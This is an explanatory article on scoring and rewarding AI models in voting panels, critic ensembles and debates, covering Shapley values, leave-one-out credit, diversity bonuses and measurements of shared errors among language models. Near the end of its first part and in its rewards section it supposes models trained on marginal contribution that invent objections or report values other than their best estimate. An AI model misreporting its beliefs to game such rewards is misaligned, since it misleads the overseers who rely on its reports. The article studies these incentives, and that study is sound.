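# Rewarding non-redundant contributions in ensembles and debates of AI models

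## What does it mean to reward a model for what it adds to a group?

A panel of AI models combines its members' outputs to judge, check or answer something. The members may vote on an answer, look for flaws in it or argue about it. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, then turns their outputs into one result. Members are usually scored on standalone accuracy, which is how often a model is right when it answers alone. They can also be scored on marginal contribution, which is the panel's score with the model minus its score without it. The two scores can differ widely, because a model with high standalone accuracy adds nothing to the panel if it is right only where other members are already right.

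### Juries, critics and debates

The simplest panel is a jury, whose members judge the same item separately and vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using juries of language models to grade other models' output. At the time, most evaluations used one large model, such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, a jury of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge. It also showed less bias toward its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much.

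A critic points out what is wrong with a piece of work. The critique may go to a person, as with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), language models caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than qualified people paid to review the code. A critic may also hold a veto. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studies software in which one vendor's model audits code written by another vendor's model, and a serious enough finding can block the code.

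In a debate, the members respond to one another. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperative debate as one of its methods. Models answer independently, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds, and then a vote or a judge decides the result. In competitive debate, models argue for opposing answers and earn a reward when a judge sides with them.

People cannot check everything that models now produce, so they use language models to evaluate other models and label their training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call this "AI oversight" in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. One reason to use several models is that a single one has biases and blind spots. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B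 marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

A second reviewer can also find what the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Adding more members may also add little new information. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent votes.

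### Scoring three critics

Suppose an overseer has ten flawed answers and three critics. Critics A and B both catch the flaws in answers 1 to 8, and critic C catches those in answers 5 to 10. The overseer rejects any answer that a critic objects to, so it rejects all ten. If each critic is scored alone on the number of flaws it catches, A and B get 8 and C gets 6, so C looks like the one to drop.

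A group reward gives every member the same amount, based on the quality of the panel's final result. Here each critic gets 10. This reward reflects what the overseer cares about, but it doesn't distinguish critics that helped from those that didn't.

To single out one member, the overseer can compare the panel with and without it. Write $N$ for the full panel and $v(S)$ for the score of a panel made up of the members in $S$. The leave-one-out contribution of member $i$ is

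$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Without A, the panel still rejects all ten answers, since B catches flaws 1 to 8 and C catches the last two. A's contribution is therefore 10 − 10 = 0, and so is B's. Without C, the least accurate critic, flaws 9 and 10 get through, so C contributes 10 − 8 = 2.

This kind of reward is older than language models. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls it the "wonderful life" reward and describes it alongside the group reward for simulated agents that each choose a night of the week. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that the name refers to comparing the actual world with, loosely, the world in which the member "had never existed".

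The reversal in the example also happens with real forecasts. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) compares three models' four-week-ahead predictions of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts, made in November 2021. Their error scores were 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4, where lower is better. The model with the worst score of the three was still the most important to the combined forecast, because almost every other model predicted slightly too few deaths and this one predicted too many.

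Leave-one-out gives no credit to members who duplicate each other, a problem that Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call its degeneration under redundancy. A and B both score zero, but removing both would lower the panel's score from 10 to 6. If only A leaves, B's contribution rises from 0 to 4. A zero therefore means that the panel can lose that member without scoring lower, as long as everyone else stays.

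The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with duplicates by considering every order in which the panel could be assembled. A member's Shapley value is its marginal contribution at the moment it joins, averaged over all those orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(E_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(E_\pi)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of members, $n!$ is the number of orders in which they can join, $\pi$ ranges over those orders, and $E_\pi$ is the set of members who join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Three critics can join in six orders. A adds 8 in the two orders where it comes first, 4 in the one order where it follows C and precedes B, and nothing in the other three, so its average is 20/6, or about 3.33. C adds 6 in the two orders where it comes first and 2 in the other four, so its average is also 20/6. B matches A, so all three critics get about 3.33.

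A shortcut gives the same answer. Under the any-objection rule, the critics who catch a flaw split the credit for it equally. A gets half of each of flaws 1 to 4 and a third of each of flaws 5 to 8, for a total of 3⅓. C gets a third of each of flaws 5 to 8 and all of flaws 9 and 10, which is also 3⅓.

Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, list the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the panel's whole score, two members that contribute equally to every possible sub-panel get equal shares, and a member that never adds anything gets nothing. When the panel votes on a single item and scores either one or zero, a member's Shapley value is the chance that it is pivotal, meaning that its vote changes the result when members join in random order. Leave-one-out contributions lack the first property, because in the example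 they add up to 2 out of a total of 10. However, Feng and colleagues point out that scoring $n$ models by leave-one-out takes only $n+1$ runs of the system, compared with $2^n$ for exact Shapley values. For a panel of nine, that is 10 runs instead of 512.

### Paying for difference, and paying for being right alone

Some rewards are intended as proxies for contribution. A difference bonus rewards output that differs from the other members' output, whether or not it is right. In the example, a critic's bonus could be the number of answers on which its verdict differs from a colleague's, averaged over its colleagues. C would get 6 points and the others 3 each, but four of C's points would come from flaws 1 to 4, which C missed.

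Developers usually mix such a bonus with a reward for accuracy. The method in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds the two, with a weight $\delta$ between them:

$$R = \delta R_{\text{acc}} + (1-\delta) R_{\text{div}}.$$

A wrong answer can still get some reward under this formula for being unusual. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies quality by diversity instead, mainly because one reward can dominate the other when they are on different scales. Multiplying also gives an answer of zero quality no reward, however unusual it is. Both methods train a single model on batches of its own answers, but either formula would work for a panel.

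A bonus for difference can reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the researchers branched a copy off a language model during training and rewarded only the copy for predictions that differed from the original's. At the weaker of two settings, the spread between the ensemble members' predictions rose by 47.5%. The members' average error rose by 2.599 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, while the error of their combined prediction fell by only 0.946 thousandths. At the stronger setting, the error of a plain average of the members' predictions rose.

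A minority reward goes only to a member who is right when most of the others are wrong. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) introduced it for groups of people. A correct vote earns 1 if $z$, the proportion of the group that votes correctly, is below one half, and 0 otherwise. In the example, C earns 2, for flaws 9 and 10, and A and B earn nothing. The paper compares this with a market reward of $1/z$, which divides a fixed total among everyone who was right. With three critics and the any-objection rule, dividing one point per flaw this way reproduces the Shapley values exactly.

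### The same critics under another rule

Now suppose the overseer rejects an answer only if a majority of the panel objects, which means two of three critics or both of two. The full panel rejects answers 1 to 8 but accepts 9 and 10, since only C objects to those. If A leaves, B and C both object only to answers 5 to 8, so the score drops from 8 to 4. A's leave-one-out contribution is therefore 4, and so is B's. If C leaves, A and B still reject all eight, so C's contribution is 0.

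| Reward | Any objection rejects (A, B, C) | A majority must object (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone score | 8, 8, 6 | 8, 8, 6 |
| Group reward | 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Shapley value | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.67, 3.67, 0.67 |
| Difference bonus | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Minority reward | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

The critics behave exactly as before, but their ranking is reversed. A model's contribution therefore depends on both the panel and the aggregation rule. The minority reward and the difference bonus do not account for the rule, so C still receives both for catching flaws 9 and 10, even though the majority overrules C on each.

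The voting rule also affects the results of real panels. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. A simple majority recognised 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the same panel recognised 30.9%. The researchers used human labels to choose the threshold of four, so another task might need a different one. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority of three judges, so a judge changes the result only when the other two disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.1% of judgments, so GPT-5.4 Thinking decided those. This figure measures GPT-5.4 Thinking's influence on the results, but not whether its votes were correct.

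The example so far contains only flawed answers, so it overstates the value of critics that object often. If we add ten sound answers and subtract a point for each one the panel rejects, C's contribution under the any-objection rule falls from 2 to −1 when C objects to three of them and A and B object to none. Pooling critics can add many false objections. In Dong's measurements, eight readings by one auditor flagged 30.0% of defective programs and 16.0% of correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three families of auditors raised those rates to 48.2% and 36.0%.

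Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, found the same trade-off in juries that accept a database query only if every member approves. Larger juries accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer right ones. They prefer this strict rule because they assume that accepting a wrong query is worse than sending a right one to a person for review. An overseer has to decide how to weigh these two errors before anyone can compute a model's contribution.

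Evaluators must also decide whether "without" a member means removing the member or replacing its underlying model. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Agents that Matter*. In a system with a central coordinator, removing members concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles, above all the coordinator, while replacing their models spread it much more evenly. They also audited a medical system and found members that improved its diagnoses while lowering its ethics scores.

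An overseer can calculate each jury member's leave-one-out contribution from stored votes. For a debate, the overseer has to rerun the conversation without that member, and the remaining members may then say different things. Jiang and colleagues avoid the rerun by using a single transcript to trace each part of the final answer to the members who supplied it. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, their method used 85.7% fewer model calls than computing Shapley values exhaustively and ranked the agents similarly.

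### Selecting models and training them

An overseer can use these scores to select models for a panel, as Rozemberczki and Sarkar do when they use Shapley values to build smaller ensembles. Selection doesn't change the models. C already made different errors from A and B, so the overseer only has to identify that difference.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's outputs and makes it more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. Feng and colleagues trained a model this way in a group with three others that stayed fixed, and rewarded it for the group's result whether or not its own answer was right. Suppose an overseer instead trained critic B on its leave-one-out contribution under the any-objection rule. B would earn nothing for repeating A's objections and would gain only by catching flaws that both A and C miss. B might learn to find such flaws, but if the scorer cannot tell real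 flaws from invented ones, it might also learn to object to answers it would otherwise have passed.

Should an overseer reward models for what they add to a panel or for their own accuracy? And does rewarding what they add lead to manufactured disagreement, meaning dissent that a model produces without evidence or belief, because someone rewards or assigns it?

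## Why does a group of models need different errors, and how much difference helps?

A panel can only cancel errors that its members don't share. If every model makes the same mistake on an item, no vote or average will correct it. How much the members' differences help depends on how the panel combines their outputs. The simplest case is averaging numbers.

### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose the true value is 10 and two models forecast 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, so their average squared error is 10. The average of the two forecasts is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 9 comes from the spread of the forecasts, because each lies 3 from their average and 3² is 9.

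Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the general rule. Let $y$ be the true value, $q_i$ the forecast of member $i$, and $\bar q$ the average of all $k$ forecasts. A member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

$$q_i - y = (q_i - \bar q) + (\bar q - y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(q_i - y)^2 = (q_i - \bar q)^2 + (\bar q - y)^2 + 2(q_i - \bar q)(\bar q - y).$$

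Now average this over the members. The last term drops out, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. Moving the spread to the other side leaves the ambiguity decomposition:

$$\underbrace{(\bar q - y)^2}_{\text{group error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (q_i - y)^2}_{\text{average error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread "ambiguity". It is never negative, so the group is never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best one. When all members agree, the spread is zero, and many identical networks provide no more information than one.

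But more spread is not always better. In the table below, one forecast stays at 8 and the other varies, while the true value is still 10.

| Second forecast | Average error | Spread | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 18 | 34 | 25 | 9 |

Suppose the true value is 10 and one model forecasts 8. A second forecast of 8 would leave the group's average at 8. A forecast of 12 is just as accurate, but it is too high instead of too low, so the errors cancel and the average is 10. A forecast of 18 adds much more spread, but it moves the average to 13, which is further from the true value than 8 is. *LoMETab* (2026) states that, for ensembles that predict from tabular data, the group's error falls only when the spread grows by more than the average error does.

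Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a simple wave from 200 examples, but held back a different 40 examples from each network. This made the networks less alike but gave each one less to learn from. The group's error was about the same as when every network used all 200 examples. In other set-ups, holding examples back sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it.

An overseer can measure spread without knowing the true value $y$, because $y$ does not appear in that term. But the average error depends on $y$, so spread alone cannot show whether a panel is accurate.

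### Why adding members stops helping

The forecasts so far are fixed numbers. To predict what happens as a panel grows, statisticians treat each model as one outcome of a training process that could have gone differently, with other data or another random starting point. A member's variance measures how much its forecast changes from one training run to the next. The covariance of two members measures how far their forecasts move together. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, give a formula that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996:

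$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar q - y)^2\big] = \text{bias} + \frac{1}{k}\,\text{variance} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\,\text{covariance}.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training runs. Bias is the squared distance between the truth and the panel's average forecast over those runs. The variance term is the average of the members' variances, and the covariance term is the average covariance over all pairs of different members. The weights arise because the variance of a sum of $k$ forecasts contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, and averaging the forecasts divides everything by $k^2$.

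In a panel of ten, variance therefore has a weight of one tenth and covariance a weight of nine tenths. As the panel grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the bias and covariance terms remain. If the members' errors move together, the covariance adds error that extra members cannot remove.

The same formula gives the effective number of votes. Suppose every member has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, so that each covariance is $r\sigma^2$. The variance and covariance terms then add up to $\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)r]/k$. For independent members, they would add up to $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of members. Setting the two equal shows how many independent members would do as well as the actual panel:

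$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

A panel of $k$ models has $k$ effective votes if their errors are independent ($r=0$) and one if their errors are identical ($r=1$). At a correlation of 0.4, five members give 1.9 effective votes, nine give 2.1 and a hundred give 2.5. The limit for a panel of any size is $1/r$, which is 2.5 at this correlation. *RoPoLL* (2026), which proposes a way of combining scores from several model judges, uses this limit to justify panels of only three. The average correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was 0.391, so its nine judges gave 2.18 effective votes.

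The formula is a simplification. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it compares the variances of raw errors only if all members have the same error variance. The formula also treats all pairs as about equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* checked this second assumption by making another estimate from the full table of pairwise correlations, and got nearly the same answer, 2.16.

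Bias, like correlation, can limit a panel. Wood and colleagues show that if the members belong to one family and differ only because of randomness in training, the panel's bias is the same as the average member's. Mixing families with different biases lowers that bias. By the same reasoning, averaging many answers from one model can reduce its random errors but not its systematic ones.

### Voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

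Many panels vote instead of averaging. If three judges are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of items. If the three judges are identical, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single judge.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, generalised the independent case in 1785. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. In a large group, the share of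 correct votes is likely to be close to each voter's probability of being right, and therefore above one half. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 94.2% of the time, and of a panel of nine 98.0%.

The weak point is the assumption that voters make errors independently. Voters that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they may rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods, which the encyclopedia calls common causes. Similar training is an obvious candidate for a common cause among language models.

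A misleading item can be a shared cause of error. For example, seven items in eight might be ordinary, with each judge right on 90% of them, while one in eight is misleading, with each judge right on only 10%. Each judge is still right on 80% of items overall, and the judges err independently within each group of items. But a majority of three is right on 85.4% of items, instead of the 89.6% it would reach if errors were independent across all items. Adding more judges makes the panel almost always right on ordinary items and almost always wrong on misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 87.5% rather than 100%.

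The errors are independent within each type of item, but the theorem can't be applied to every type separately, because it also requires voters to be right more often than not, and on misleading items they aren't. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It concludes that the idea of infallible crowds is untenable, although larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones, as they are in this example.

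### When disagreement hurts a vote

Even the average correlation between judges' errors does not determine how accurate a panel's vote will be. The table shows three judges that are each right on 80% of items, with their errors arranged in four ways.

| How the errors fall | Error correlation | Effective number of votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same item | −0.25 | 6 | 100% |
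| Independently | 0 | 3 | 89.6% |
| Always in pairs | 0.375 | 1.7 | 70% |
| Always all together | 1 | 1 | 80% |

When errors come in pairs, each pair of judges is wrong together on 10% of items, and all three judges are right on the remaining 70%. A majority vote is therefore wrong on 30% of items, while one judge alone, or three identical judges, would be wrong on 20%. The panel does worse even though it has 1.7 effective votes by the formula. The effective number of votes measures how well averaging reduces error, so it can mislead when the panel votes instead.

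Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, explain these results by separating the disagreement into two parts:

$$\text{group error} = \text{average error} - \text{good diversity} + \text{bad diversity}.$$

Good diversity is the share of all votes that go against a correct majority, and bad diversity is the share that go against a wrong one. The group's error equals the average individual error minus good diversity plus bad diversity. For example, three judges might have an average error of 20%. If no two of them err on the same item, every wrong vote is outvoted by two correct ones, so good diversity is 20% and the group's error is zero. If their errors always come in pairs, two wrong judges outvote the correct one on 30% of items. A third of the votes on those items are correct, so bad diversity is 10% and the group's error is 20% + 10% = 30%.

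The name "bad" is slightly misleading, because the judge in the minority was right, and the panel would have been just as wrong if that judge had joined the majority. Brown and Kuncheva describe such votes as wasted, because the panel had a correct answer available and did not use it. A minority reward goes to exactly these votes, but they improve the panel's result only once enough members cast them to change the majority.

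Larger panels can waste more correct votes. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) shows that a majority vote's error rate can approach twice the average error rate of its members, because nearly half of the voters can be right and still be outvoted.

Such extremes seem to be rare in practice. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define a condition called competence that rules them out. Roughly, the majority must be narrowly right at least as often as it is narrowly wrong, wherever the cutoff for "narrowly" is set. The panel whose errors come in pairs fails this condition because it loses by one vote on 30% of items and never wins by one. Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent group's majority vote is at least as accurate as its average member. The condition held in all the ensembles they checked, which included image classifiers,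 text classifiers and decision trees.

Their theorem does not guarantee that a group will beat its best member. If one judge is right on 95% of items and two independent judges are each right on 70%, the majority vote of the three is right on only 88.9%. That is well above their average of 78.3%, but the overseer would do better to use the best judge alone.

Theisen and colleagues also work out how much a vote can help. They divide the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree by the members' average error rate, and call the result the disagreement-error ratio, or DER. The improvement from voting is the fraction of the average error that the vote removes. For a competent group choosing between two answers,

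$$\text{DER} \;\geq\; \text{improvement} \;\geq\; \text{DER} - 1.$$

The same amount of disagreement helps more when members are more accurate. If members are wrong on 20% of items and disagree on 5%, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.25, so voting removes at most a quarter of the errors. If they are wrong on only 4% and still disagree on 5%, the ratio is 1.25, so voting removes at least a quarter.

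The ratio of disagreement to error was low for many neural networks. Theisen and colleagues took 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained from a different random starting point, and trained them further on seven language tasks. On every task the ratio was below 1 and voting helped little. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained much more from voting. The difference seems to be related to how closely the models fit their training data. Large networks that could fit it perfectly tended to disagree little relative to their errors, so different random starting points alone were not enough for voting to help much.

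### Managing diversity instead of maximising it

Wood and colleagues bring these results into one framework. For squared error they show that

$$\text{expected error} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity},$$

where diversity is the spread from the ambiguity decomposition, averaged over training runs. Unlike Ueda and Nakano's formula, this one uses the members' own biases and variances, and puts everything that comes from combining them into one term. An equation of the same form holds for several other scores, including cross-entropy, a common score for probability forecasts. Each score needs a matching aggregation rule. For cross-entropy, the panel has to multiply the members' probabilities for each answer, take the $k$-th root, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

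For all of these scores, the diversity term depends only on the members' outputs, so in the example with forecasts of 8 and 14, the group's error is 9 lower than the average error whatever the true value is. If the true value were 20, the average error would be 90 and the group's error would be 81.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, however, disagreement can help or hurt, depending on the correct answer. Suppose three judges vote yes, yes and no. If the correct answer is yes, combining the votes lowers the error from the judges' average of one third to zero. If the correct answer is no, combining them raises the error from an average of two thirds to one. The votes and the amount of disagreement are the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, the effect of diversity depends on the correct labels for every possible aggregation rule. An overseer without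 labels can therefore count how often the judges disagree, but cannot tell from that count whether the disagreement helps.

Even where the diversity term can be computed without labels, a larger one lowers the error only if bias and variance stay the same, which they usually don't. Wood and colleagues compared a group of small neural networks with a group of large ones at reading handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the large ones were so much more accurate individually that their group did better. In experiments that changed only the number of members, diversity almost perfectly predicted how much the group gained over its members. It was a much weaker predictor when they averaged ten decision trees and made the trees deeper, which changed bias and variance along with diversity.

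For this reason, Wood and colleagues conclude that developers should manage a trade-off between bias, variance and diversity instead of maximising diversity. Earlier attempts to find a single number to maximise had also had little success. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten measures and found that none predicted a group's accuracy clearly better than the rest.

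### Does diversity trump ability?

A well-known result appears to support a stronger claim. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated simple agents searching for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved ahead whenever one of its steps reached a higher value. When it got stuck, the next agent continued from the same point, and the search ended when no agent could find a higher value.

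With steps of up to 12 points, the ten agents that did best alone reached an average value of 92.56 as a group, while ten randomly chosen agents reached 94.53. With steps of up to 20 points, the best agents reached 93.52 and the random ones 96.08. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summarised this as "diversity trumps ability" and added a theorem to explain it. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that some agent can improve on any other solution, and that one agent is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, a large enough group of randomly chosen agents outperforms an equally large group of the best agents from a still larger pool.

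In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs an extra condition, that no two solutions have the same value. It also relies on a pool with unlimited copies of each agent. Thompson illustrates this with six agents, one of which is picked by each roll of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six agents, which by assumption can always find the best solution together. Among 10,000 rolls, the fifty top performers will almost certainly all be copies of the best agent, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins because it contains all six agents, including the best one. The theorem does not cover an overseer choosing three models from a list of ten different ones.

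The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and Thompson reproduced its results. But groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity had caused the random groups' success, the most diverse groups should have done better. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

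Unlike the members of many panels, their agents can all see which of two solutions has the higher value, so an agent with strange methods can never make the result worse. Models searching for code that passes a fixed set of tests are in a similar position. Models voting on whether an answer is true have no such check, so an unusual member can make the result worse.

### What this means for rewards

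In all of these results, difference is useful only if it lowers the group's error. A bonus for difference itself can favor forecasts that help less or even do harm. In the example with a true value of 10, the forecast of 8 alone has a squared error of 4. Adding a forecast of 12 lowers the group's squared error by 4, adding 14 lowers it by 3, and adding 18 raises it by 5. The spreads are 4, 9 and 25, so a bonus based on spread would rank these three forecasts in the opposite order.

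A member's share of the spread is also a poor measure of its contribution. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, treats how hard a model is to replace as the practical counterpart of that share, though the two can differ. The forecasts of 8 and 14 are equally far from their average, so they have equal shares. But removing the 8 would raise the group's error from 1 to 16, while removing the 14 would raise it only to 4.

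Marginal contribution directly measures a model's effect on the group, but it can reward a model for reporting a value other than its best estimate. Suppose a model correctly estimates a value as 10 and correctly predicts that the other model will report 8. If it reports 10, the group's average is 9, an error of 1. If it reports 12, the average is exactly right. A reward for marginal contribution is therefore higher for the false report, while a reward for standalone accuracy is higher for the true one. A majority vote between two options removes this incentive, since a vote for the correct answer can never turn a right result into a wrong one.

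## How often do today's models make the same mistakes?

How much a panel gains depends on how often its members fail on the same items. Researchers have measured this overlap in several ways since 2025, and their results vary considerably with what they count.

### Four measures of shared error

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option.

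The two models therefore give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree on a third of them. This measure doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong. It would still be 60% if both were wrong on only 5 questions and agreed on 3 of them.

The pairwise error correlation depends on how often both models are wrong, but not on which wrong options they choose. If two models were each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. These models are both wrong on 10%, and the maximum possible is 20%, so the correlation is (10 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 0.375.

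Goel and colleagues use both kinds of information in a score called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. The two models in the example agree on 76% of questions, with both right on 70% and both giving the same wrong answer on 6%. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 65.3%. CAPA is therefore 0.31, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model that splits 51 to 49 between two answers counts as almost identical to one that splits 49 to 51.

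The co-failure rate, the share of items on which every model is wrong, is 10% for this pair. Adding a third model can only lower that rate or leave it unchanged.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

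More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often in cases where both were wrong. The pattern held after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models shared a developer. It also held on a third task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions and the researchers checked those ratings against their own.

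Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

A faulty answer key could produce some of this pattern. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked as an error, and these questions make up a larger share of a model's mistakes as it makes fewer real ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Across 15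 small models, average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

Both 2025 comparisons used models that are now old. The newer studies tend to be more practical and examine what happens when someone combines models.

### Panels that fail to beat their best member

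*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models as judges and found that their votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine judges were right on 29% of the pairs and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, or 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of pairs they all got wrong would have been less than one. On 29 of those 51 pairs, the judges all chose the same wrong label, so their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

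The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

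Ten human annotators would provide 5.8 effective votes on these items, by the same paper's estimate. The comparison favours the humans because a majority vote among the same group of annotators determined the correct answers.

A panel of 15 models also lost to its best member in a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked the models 305 four-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best member, was right on 90.5% of them, and the majority vote was right on 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 members and the models' average accuracy of 74.6%. It lost to the best member partly because it gave equal weight to models that were right on fewer than 60% of questions.

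At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this figure gives little evidence that the models collectively know the answers. If 15 models guessed independently and at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, since the chance that all 15 miss is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%. Manrique and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they take the figure to mean that voting fails to recover answers the models collectively know.

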